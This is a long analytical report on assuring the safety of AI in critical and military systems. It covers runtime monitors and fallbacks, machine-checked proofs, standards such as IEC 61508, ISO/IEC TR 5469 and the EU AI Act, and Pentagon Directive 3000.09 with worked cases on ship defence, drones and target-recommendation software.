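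Supporters reply that every safety argument relies on some model of the world, and that writing the model down lets critics find its mistakes. A model can also be deliberately pessimistic. If the vessel's engineers allow for heating at 3°C per second instead of 2, the trip point falls to 349°C, and the contaminated ingredient no longer causes a failure. A monitor can also check for signs that the model is wrong and switch to the fallback if they appear.

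Detecting such signs takes time, though. With a thermometer accurate to 3°C, the vessel's monitor might need 13 seconds to confirm that the contents were heating at 3°C per second rather than 2. The contents would warm by 39°C in that time and by another 45°C before cooling started, so this check is certain to save the vessel only if the problem began below 316°C.

The reply is therefore convincing for systems with well-understood physics and room for a generous safety margin. It is much weaker for a hospital or a battlefield, where the model would have to include how patients or enemies behave, and a margin wide enough to cover every possibility might prevent the AI from doing anything.

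### Cheaper proofs

Proving software correct used to take so much work that few projects attempted it. The best-known one that did is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers reported in 2009 that the proof had taken about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. In 2026, AI models write long proofs, and a program such as Lean checks each step. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a wrong step fails the check.

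Engineers can therefore verify safeguards that they would previously only have tested, and repeat the proofs after every change. They can also use more elaborate monitors. For instance, a monitor that took account of the vessel's pressure and contents might safely allow a higher temperature than one with a single fixed threshold.

However easy proofs become to produce, somebody still has to measure whether the contents heat up by at most 2°C per second, and somebody has to read the statement that the AI has proved. Suppose the statement is "the cooling starts whenever the sensor is working and the reading is 365 or more". The proof may be flawless, but the statement would still be true if the system did nothing when the sensor failed. If an AI writes the specification as well as the proof, a busy reviewer may see that the checker has accepted the proof and not examine the specification. As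 proofs become easier to produce, assessors should spend more of their time on the model and the specification.

### When the system cannot stop

Runtime assurance needs a fallback that keeps the system safe, though not necessarily by stopping it. For an aircraft, which can't stop in flight, Hobbs and colleagues describe a fallback in which it circles clear of obstacles. This is safe only until the fuel runs low. If the aircraft needs 20 minutes of fuel to reach a runway and land, the monitor must hand control to the fallback while at least that much remains, plus a margin for wind. The fallback must also be able to land the aircraft without the AI.

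A ventilator's fallback might be a fixed breathing rate with a cap on pressure and an alarm to call a nurse. That could keep many patients alive until the nurse arrives, but a setting that suits one patient may injure another with stiff lungs. The recoverable states therefore differ between patients, and staff would have to set the fallback for each patient and change it as the illness develops. If a patient is so unstable that no fixed setting would be safe for the few minutes before help arrives, the switching rule can't protect them. The hospital then needs someone at the bedside or strong evidence that the AI itself is safe.

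The problem is harder when a ship's radar shows an object that could be either a missile or an airliner, and the ship must fire within seconds or not at all. Firing may destroy an airliner, while holding fire may let a missile kill the crew. No command is safe in both cases, so the current state isn't recoverable and the switching rule has nothing safe to switch to. A simple fallback, such as never firing without approval, only determines which of the two errors the ship risks.

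A verified monitor can still enforce narrower limits on the ship's weapons. It can block fire into a civil air corridor, or at an object too slow to be a missile, if its position and speed data are right. The designers can also add sensors that identify objects earlier, while there is still time to check. If an object is still ambiguous in the last few seconds, the outcome depends on how well the AI or the crew can tell a missile from an airliner, which a proof about the monitor does not show.

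## Standards that apply across sectors

A manufacturer that has built a safeguard or written a safety case still has to convince people outside the company, and a certificate is often the quickest way to do so. Its value depends on what the certifier examined. To certify a shutdown system to IEC 61508, the certifier checks one safety function against a limit on how often it may fail. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, involves checking that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks. A well-run company can still sell a dangerous dosing program, so a hospital will learn little from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate about how often the program fails.

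### IEC 61508 and AI

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and barely mentions AI. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point to a table in which AI for "fault correction" is not recommended at SIL 2, 3 or 4. At SIL 1 the table is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021). A developer may still use a technique that is "not recommended" by justifying it to the assessor. The entry covers only control systems that use AI to correct their own faults, and Braband and Schäbe argue that it doesn't rule out AI that performs the control function itself. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, a planned amendment to the rail software standard EN 50716 would clear up misunderstandings about AI without changing the technical requirements.

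Even if the table doesn't rule out an AI function, showing that the function meets its SIL is difficult. Analysts can assign the SIL in the usual way, because they derive it from the consequences of failure and treat the control system as a black box. But IEC 61508 treats design mistakes as the only cause of software failure, and it lists development methods for avoiding them at each SIL. A learned program makes some errors even when its developers follow every method, so Braband and Schäbe want those errors counted against the function's allowance of dangerous failures.

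That allowance is small. Suppose a SIL 2 function in continuous use may fail dangerously once in a million hours, and hardware failures account for 40% of this. If a camera system classifies ten images a second and any wrong answer is dangerous, it may misclassify only one image in 60 billion. Collecting a good service record would also take a long time. For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

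They also expect that an assistance system will normally need no SIL if a human can always override it. Human oversight would then exempt the system from the standard's strictest demands, so the designer should first have to show that a person can notice an error and override the system in time to prevent harm.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) concludes that fixed lists of measures for each SIL can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that developers choose their own measures and argue in an assurance case (another name for a safety case) that these are sufficient. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, already takes this approach. This makes assessments less consistent, because two assessors may accept different evidence for the same product.

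A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds few requirements on AI and relies instead on a classification from ISO/IEC TR 5469.

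### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 lets a designer claim

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. As a technical report it sets no requirements, so a supplier's claim of "compliance with TR 5469" is meaningless. The report may still matter after an accident, because, as Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, courts treat even purely informative documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

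The report covers three uses of AI:

- AI performs a safety function, as when a neural network recognises a hand near a saw and stops the blade.
- A conventional safety function protects equipment that AI controls, as when a pressure switch guards a vessel.
- AI helps engineers to develop a safety function, as when a language model writes the code for a shutdown system.

It then divides these uses into levels according to how much the AI can affect safety. The examples in the table are illustrations.

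| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make its decisions | A network stops the saw |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network reports dirt on the saw's camera |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A language model writes the shutdown code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot make automated decisions | A language model writes the code for a fault display |
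| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A network controls the vessel, and so determines how often the pressure switch has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A network on an isolated computer forecasts sales |

The AI also belongs to one of three technology classes. In class I, engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. This class includes simple formulas with a few weights set by hand, and can include learned weights if engineers can analyse and verify them. In class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that establish the necessary properties. In class III, no known methods are sufficient. A single product can span several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may be in class I while the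 network itself is in class II or III.

The level and the class together determine what a designer can claim:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards, plus further requirements suited to the level | No sufficient method known in January 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

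At levels A1 to C, the scheme also applies only to AI that has finished learning before it goes into use, so it would not cover a dosing program that kept adjusting itself to each patient.

The only route for a class III network is therefore level D, which is harder to reach than it looks. With only its interlock for protection, the pressurised vessel discussed earlier would burst about once in 100 years if the AI issued one bursting command a year. If retraining made the AI issue that command every day, the vessel would burst about every 100 days, even with the same interlock. An AI controller with a separate interlock is therefore at level C unless the engineers can show that the AI's behaviour makes no difference. They could do this by designing the interlock for the most frequent demands the AI could physically make.

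The boundary between classes II and III is the weakest part of the scheme. It depends on whether suitable methods exist for a particular use, and TR 5469 has no test that settles this, so a manufacturer who claims class II has to defend the claim. TR 5469 suggests considering the stages of gathering data, learning from it and producing outputs. For each stage, the developer chooses the properties the AI needs, the methods for showing that it has them and the criteria for accepting the results. An assurance case can then bring these together. A small network that takes a handful of sensor readings might qualify for class II, since a verifier can check it over whole ranges of readings, but a language model that reads free text almost certainly would not.

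The report is blunter about the limits of human oversight than most official documents. It accepts that a person may supervise the system, but warns that this sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an autonomous car because the car seems to be driving too carefully.

Ladkin doubts that the report's description of AI fits every safety-related system. The report describes a model that takes inputs and produces an output such as a prediction, whereas NASA has flown an F-15 on which a neural network continually adjusted the commands to the control surfaces. The passage Ladkin quotes differs from the published text, so some of the detailed objections may no longer apply. But the published text still uses prediction as an example, which would give a designer of adaptive controls little help.

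### The TS 22440 series

The successor to TR 5469 is meant to contain requirements. ISO and IEC began it as a single technical specification, TS 22440, then dropped that project in May 2024 and split the work into three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification ranks below a full international standard and is voluntary, but an assessor can check a product against it. According to BSI, Britain's national standards body, AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the series together.

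The series covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements on processes, methods and architectures, among other things, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. The series was still in preparation in 2026. Part 3 was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. A committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication.

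The 2025 draft of the new IEC 61508, which BSI opened to public comment, applies to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes class III software. If the new edition appears before TS 22440 is ready, it will refer developers of class II systems to requirements that have not been published.

According to the draft's notes, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 chip for running neural networks, and a buyer might wrongly conclude that the network itself had reached SIL 3.

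Until the requirements are in place, developers have to make their own case that their systems are safe. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, acknowledges in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that there are no generally agreed norms of good safety practice for AI. It recommends precaution where the consequences could be severe and there is real uncertainty, and warns that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

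### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

These documents use "risk" in two senses, and TR 5469 defines both. In functional safety, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In organisational management, it is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include the loss of a contract as well as the death of a patient.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how a company manages AI. The company has to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks and its systems' possible effects on people, choose controls from an annex or explain why it left them out, and audit itself. An outside body can certify that it does all this. The standard includes guidance on having people review and override an AI's output, but the company decides where to use such reviews, and the standard sets no limits on how many errors a reviewer may miss or how often the product may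 fail. A certificate may cover only some of the company's activities, so a buyer should check that it covers the product in question.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is voluntary and offers no certification. Its advice is grouped under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations should define and document how people oversee a system, and show that the remaining risk doesn't exceed their tolerance, which NIST leaves them to set. Two hospitals could therefore both follow the framework while one accepted a hundred times as many dosing deaths as the other. The framework does recommend that, if a system presents catastrophic risks, its development and use stop safely until the organisation can manage them.

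These documents help with assurance. A company that tracks its software versions and investigates complaints is more likely to notice that an update has invalidated its evidence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case criticised it for lacking evidence of such practices. But that evidence supports a claim about a failure rate only if somebody has measured the rate.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and AI in many products that already need an independent check before sale. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

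Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, remove them by design as far as technically feasible, and control or explain the rest. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand. Any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit like HSE's one in 10,000 a year, so the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable.

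Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but sets no numerical thresholds. Providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions and guard against manipulated data. If the system keeps learning, they must also prevent its own outputs from corrupting what it learns. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness.

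Article 14 deals with human oversight, and most of it is addressed to designers. They must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
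- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation that uses the system has a matching duty, under Article 26, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A person who monitors the system and has a working stop button may be enough, except that two people must separately confirm a match by remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. Article 14 is also hard to apply to the systems for which oversight is weakest. A ventilator has no safe state to stop in, and a protection device that acts within a tenth of a second leaves nobody time to press a button. A strict reading of "effectively overseen" would keep such systems off the market, while a loose one would accept as oversight an engineer setting the limits in advance and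 reading the logs afterwards. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" lets providers argue for the loose reading. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since trained physicians in the Pakistani trial still followed planted errors.

Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, are supposed to settle such questions. A provider who follows one is legally presumed to have met the corresponding duty. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set on AI, due by April 2025, but the first draft reached public consultation only in October 2025. That draft covers quality management and is separate from ISO/IEC 42001, which was not written to show that a product meets the Act. IEC 61508 isn't a harmonised standard either, though *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022)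 points out that a manufacturer can still use it to support a declaration of conformity.

The Commission's main argument for delaying the duties was that the standards were late. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as power and water supply, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In general, the duties won't cover a system put on the market before they start to apply unless its design later changes significantly. This gives manufacturers some reason to launch before they have to produce the evidence.

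### Legal force, targets and human oversight compared

| Document | Legal force | Quantitative target | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it; certifiable | Yes, a failure limit for each SIL | A person can be part of a safety system, but the standard has little detail on human factors |
| IEC 61508, third edition (draft) | As above, once published | Yes, but not for class III software | Human factors considered in the hazard analysis; otherwise refers to outside guidance |
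| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | None; information only | No | Warns that a supervisor may not reduce the risk enough and can add to it |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 series (in preparation) | Voluntary, with requirements in Part 1 | For use with standards that set SILs | Text not final |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary; certifies an organisation | No | The organisation decides |
| NIST framework (2023) | Voluntary; no certificate | No | The organisation defines and documents its own process |
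| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 15 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No; the provider sets thresholds and declares accuracy | Required for high-risk systems, with no minimum catch rate |

The documents written for AI set no numerical failure limits, and there is no settled way to apply the limits in other documents to neural networks. A regulator who wants a numerical limit for an AI system has to ask for a safety case that sets one for the particular use and justifies it.

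### Who does the checking

IEC writes standards but does not certify anything. Its 2025 draft of the software part includes the usual notice that independent bodies do the certification and that IEC is not responsible for their work. Manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, which gives the certifiers some reason to be accommodating.

Under the AI Act, providers often assess their own systems. For example, the provider of a safety component in a power or water network checks its system against the Act, draws up a declaration and registers the system, without needing outside approval first. Where product law already requires a notified body, that body also checks the AI requirements. Notified bodies are independent organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has designated to assess products before sale.

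Inspection by a notified body does not guarantee that a product is safe. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was inspecting its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. The court held that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules at the time to make unannounced visits or examine the implants. The EU has since tightened those rules, but an assessor of AI can make the same mistake by reading a developer's procedures without testing the model that customers will receive.

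Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its government wants a market of independent assurance firms. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025 proposed starting with the assessors, through a code of ethics, a skills framework and, later, professional certification or registration. It also proposed an £11 million innovation fund and work to establish what information developers should give assessors, who can do little without access to the system and its test data. These measures might produce better assessors, but the assessors would still need standards to assess systems against.

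### General-purpose models

That gap is widest for general-purpose models such as GPT or Claude, which have no agreed product-safety standard. A functional safety assessor starts from one function and asks how often it may fail, but these models have no fixed list of functions.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is the closest thing to a common rulebook. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to assess large-scale dangers, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. They set their own levels of acceptable risk. The code does not address reliability in a particular job, so a model that passed every assessment might still misread one drug label in a thousand.

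A manufacturer that builds such a model into a safety-related product therefore has to produce the evidence itself. It can keep the model at level D, behind conventional safeguards that work whatever the model does, or write a safety case for one version in one use. If it writes a safety case, it also needs a contract that prohibits the supplier from changing the model without notice.

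## Assurance of military AI

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and armed forces mostly write their own rules for AI weapons and check their own compliance. In the United States, the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012. It binds the armed forces but is not a law, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. The version described here, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect in January 2023.

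### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A ship's gun that selects which incoming missile to shoot at is autonomous, even if a sailor is watching it. An autonomous system is operator-supervised if a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may track them, time the shot and steer itself. A missile that homes in on the aircraft a pilot chose is one example.

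The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad to qualify as one.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although people often take it to mean that a person has to approve each shot. Its approval process allows for some weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding whether to switch such a weapon on, for how long and over what area. Michael Horowitz, who led the directive's revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

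The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a weapon operates. That is a fair objection to having one rule for every weapon, but somebody then has to define "appropriate" for each one, for example by specifying what a commander must know before switching it on and how old that information can be.

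Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. The weapon must also finish each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further operator input. Testers can check this last requirement more easily than most, because a clock and a position fix are enough to enforce it. Any change made after a weapon's first operational tests requires further testing to confirm that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

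The directive makes one of the Pentagon's under secretaries responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but doesn't set any itself. It explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never firing. The officials who decide what is acceptable work for the department that wants the weapon.

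Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before they enter service. Two of the officials are the same both times: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the head of research for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. Before a weapon enters service, the officials must verify its test results, legal review and operator training, and confirm that somebody is monitoring for changes in how and where it operates. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures requires a new review.

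Several kinds of weapon need no senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base or a crewed ship or vehicle against very fast or very numerous attacks, and that target equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers.

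These weapons must still be tested. The exemption for local defence could cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, like those that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons.

### The update ordered in June 2026

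On 5 June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which called for faster use of AI in warfare and gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update would pose to American and allied forces. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement.

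By the rule of 3/n, 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate of at most 1%. If the Pentagon cut the trials to 100, a test without failures would show only that the rate was at most 3%.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. According to Just Security, the update was still pending in late July. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a new version since. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in force.

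The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up its drone forces. The command is due to reach initial operational capability by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The article lists deadlines concerning guidance to the forces, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but none concerning testing.

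### The Senate committee's draft rules

Congress could make parts of the directive law, and then the Pentagon could no longer drop them by itself. The Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions:

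- Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and end an attack.
- The weapon must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control.
- It must give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon's operational test office must ensure that the weapon works in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
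- Nobody may use AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Its draft bill repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't set out what that judgement would involve. According to NOTUS, the bill would also put some of the directive's testing protocols into law. It would require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, so legislators could inspect evidence that only the Pentagon might otherwise see.

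The incident repository may be the most useful provision for assurance. Near misses happen more often than fatal errors, so they can reveal a problem before it kills anyone. But to estimate a failure rate, the Pentagon would also have to record how often each weapon was switched on without incident.

The draft rules become law only if both houses of Congress pass the same text and the president signs it. Testing also depends on money, and the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds. The office would then probably have to observe fewer trials itself and rely more on data from the programmes seeking approval.

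### How MIL-STD-882E and JSP 936 grade risk

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow MIL-STD-882E, the US military's 2012 system safety standard. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the outcome could be and how likely that outcome is during the system's life. The most severe category starts at one death or a loss of $10 million. The table shows the grades for hazards in that category, using the standard's example probabilities. Pentagon acquisition rules determine who can accept each level of risk.

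| Probability of a fatal accident | Risk level | Who can accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme manager |

Representatives of the forces that will use the system must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk. The standard identifies who is responsible for each decision, but it does not forbid any level of risk. Its grades are also coarse. Shooting down an airliner gets the same severity grade as killing one person, and a probability of 1 in 2,000 gets the same grade as 1 in 900,000.

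The standard treats software differently because the probability of a software failure is hard to estimate. The more control the software has, the more thoroughly engineers must examine it. If a software error could kill someone before anything could intervene, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. If a person has to complete the software's command and there are independent safeguards, engineers can skip the code analysis. If the software only provides information for an operator's decision, they can skip the design analysis too.

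Claiming that a person makes the final decision reduces the scrutiny the software receives. If that person approves nearly everything, the software has more control than its category suggests. Analysing a neural network's code is of limited use.

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's uses of AI, not only weapons. Teams must assess ethical risks as well as safety, and riskier projects need higher-level approval. Each major part of the ministry appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how that part applies the ministry's AI principles. British policy on weapons calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", which is as open to interpretation as the American phrase.

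Older safety rules also apply in Britain. Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case. Under a system introduced after the Nimrod review, senior officers called duty holders are personally responsible for risks to life in the activities they command. The American hazard grades let a reviewer compare hazards quickly, but they don't show the reasoning behind them. A British reviewer can examine the reasoning in the safety case, unless the case is a paper exercise, as the Nimrod's was.

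### A ship under missile attack

A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying 5 metres above the water only once it is within about 28 km. At 800 metres per second, the missile will hit the ship 35 seconds later. Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track and the ship must fire at least 5 seconds before impact, which leaves 20 seconds to approve shots. An officer who needs 5 seconds to approve each shot can approve four, so if eight missiles arrive together, four get through.

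The US Navy has made both kinds of error, failing to fire on an attacker and firing on a civilian aircraft. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automatic gun was on standby and never fired. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. A person made the decision to fire, and the crew thought the airliner was descending towards them even though the ship's own system had correctly recorded it climbing.

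Against eight fast missiles, the captain can only exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at. For example, they could restrict it to objects flying below 100 metres. This would have protected Flight 655, which was thousands of metres up, but it would also stop the automatic mode from shooting at missiles that dive from high altitude.

Exercises can provide evidence about this judgement. The navy could simulate missile attacks near civil air routes and measure how often captains enable the automatic mode with an airliner in range, and how often the system then fires at the airliner. It should also check whether the system qualifies as operator-supervised, which would exempt it from senior review. A sailor could shut down the whole system in 20 seconds but could not judge eight separate engagements in that time. Being able to shut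 the system down provides little protection if doing so means that the missiles hit the ship.

### A drone that has lost its link

Jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Just Security describes Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian drones attacked Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators selected the targets, and the drones could continue by themselves if they lost the signal. Losing the link did little to make the operators' judgement less reliable, because a parked bomber is likely to be in the same place a minute later.

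In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a specific tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. It isn't clear whether the attack directive lets the drones hunt for the individual tanks, since nobody has approved attacks on just any armoured vehicles in the area.

A tank moving at 30 km/h can travel 10 km in the 20 minutes after it is sighted, so the drones might have to search more than 300 square kilometres. Suppose that area contains 200 other vehicles, and the drones' software mistakes one in 1,000 of these for a tank. If the drones examine them all, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 18%. If the sighting were a minute old, the search area would be 400 times smaller and, with the same density of vehicles, the chance would be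 about 0.05%. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the operator's decision becomes less relevant as it ages.

Designers can therefore make an approval expire. A drone might continue for one minute and search within 500 metres of the last sighting, then break off if it hasn't found the target. These limits make the directive's rule about time and area specific. Unlike the ship, the drone usually has a reasonably safe way to stop. But an enemy can defeat such drones by jamming them, so commanders will be tempted to extend the limits. A wasted drone is usually an acceptable loss, unless soldiers were depending on the strike.

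Investigators may be unable to tell afterwards whether a drone chose its own target. A 2021 UN report described the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya without a data link to their operators, and some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous. According to Just Security, the manufacturer disputes this. The Senate committee's record-keeping rule would be difficult to apply to such drones, because a drone that has lost its link can't transmit its records before it explodes.

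### Software that selects targets for approval

A human is in the loop when software recommends targets and an officer approves each one. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported claims by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that an AI system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The sources said that about 10% of its identifications were wrong and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds reviewing each one. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined each target independently.

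Whatever the truth about Lavender, the reported figures illustrate how human approval of software's recommendations can fail. Suppose software recommends 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got 45% of cases right when the suggestion was wrong. If the approving officers did equally well, they would approve attacks on 55 people the software had misidentified. They might do worse, since the reported 20 seconds leaves no time to look for independent information.

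Directive 3000.09 provides few safeguards here. It doesn't apply to software that doesn't count as a weapon system, and it requires no senior review of weapons that attack only approved targets, because it classes them as semi-autonomous. An officer's approval can therefore exempt a system from senior review even if the officer rarely catches mistakes. Just Security points out that it is also unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would apply to AI agents that propose whole courses of action to commanders.

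An army that relies on such approvals could measure how often officers catch errors by planting some, such as the files of people it knows to be harmless. It could also limit recommendations per hour and require a second source of intelligence that the software hasn't used. These measures would slow approvals, but an officer judging whether someone is a militant seldom has to decide as quickly as a ship's crew does.

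### Whether speed requires autonomy

One argument for autonomy is that some attacks arrive faster than people can respond. If a force insists on human approval, some of its people will die whom an automatic defence would have saved. An enemy can exploit the delay by sending more missiles at once or jamming the links that carry approvals. If one side removes the delay, the other is under pressure to do the same.

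This argument is convincing for the ship, which may have no defence without an automatic one. It is less convincing for attacks on buildings or people, because commanders often choose the pace of those attacks. Even where a person is too slow, the machine may not be accurate enough, so a navy still needs evidence that its automatic mode would prevent more deaths than it would cause.

If opposing militaries use automatic systems that respond to each other, a false alarm on one side could start an exchange of fire before anyone understands what has happened. Each side may have tested its own system thoroughly, but neither can realistically test how the two systems would interact.

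### Testing against an enemy that adapts

Opponents of autonomous weapons can reply that no test covers an enemy who adapts, because an enemy has reason to create conditions that the tests did not include. Paul Scharre recounts an example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). US Marines spent several days helping engineers train an AI system to detect people approaching, then tried to reach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, because it had learned to recognise people walking.

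Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries", but testers can only try the tricks they think of. The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram AI weapons quickly. Quick updates help after an enemy finds a weakness, but they make it harder to complete the tests. A test range that runs 20 trials a day needs 15 days for 300 trials. If the enemy's tactics force a new software version every 14 days, each version will be out of date before its tests are finished. Simulation and evidence from earlier versions can reduce the testing needed if the update hasn't changed much else.

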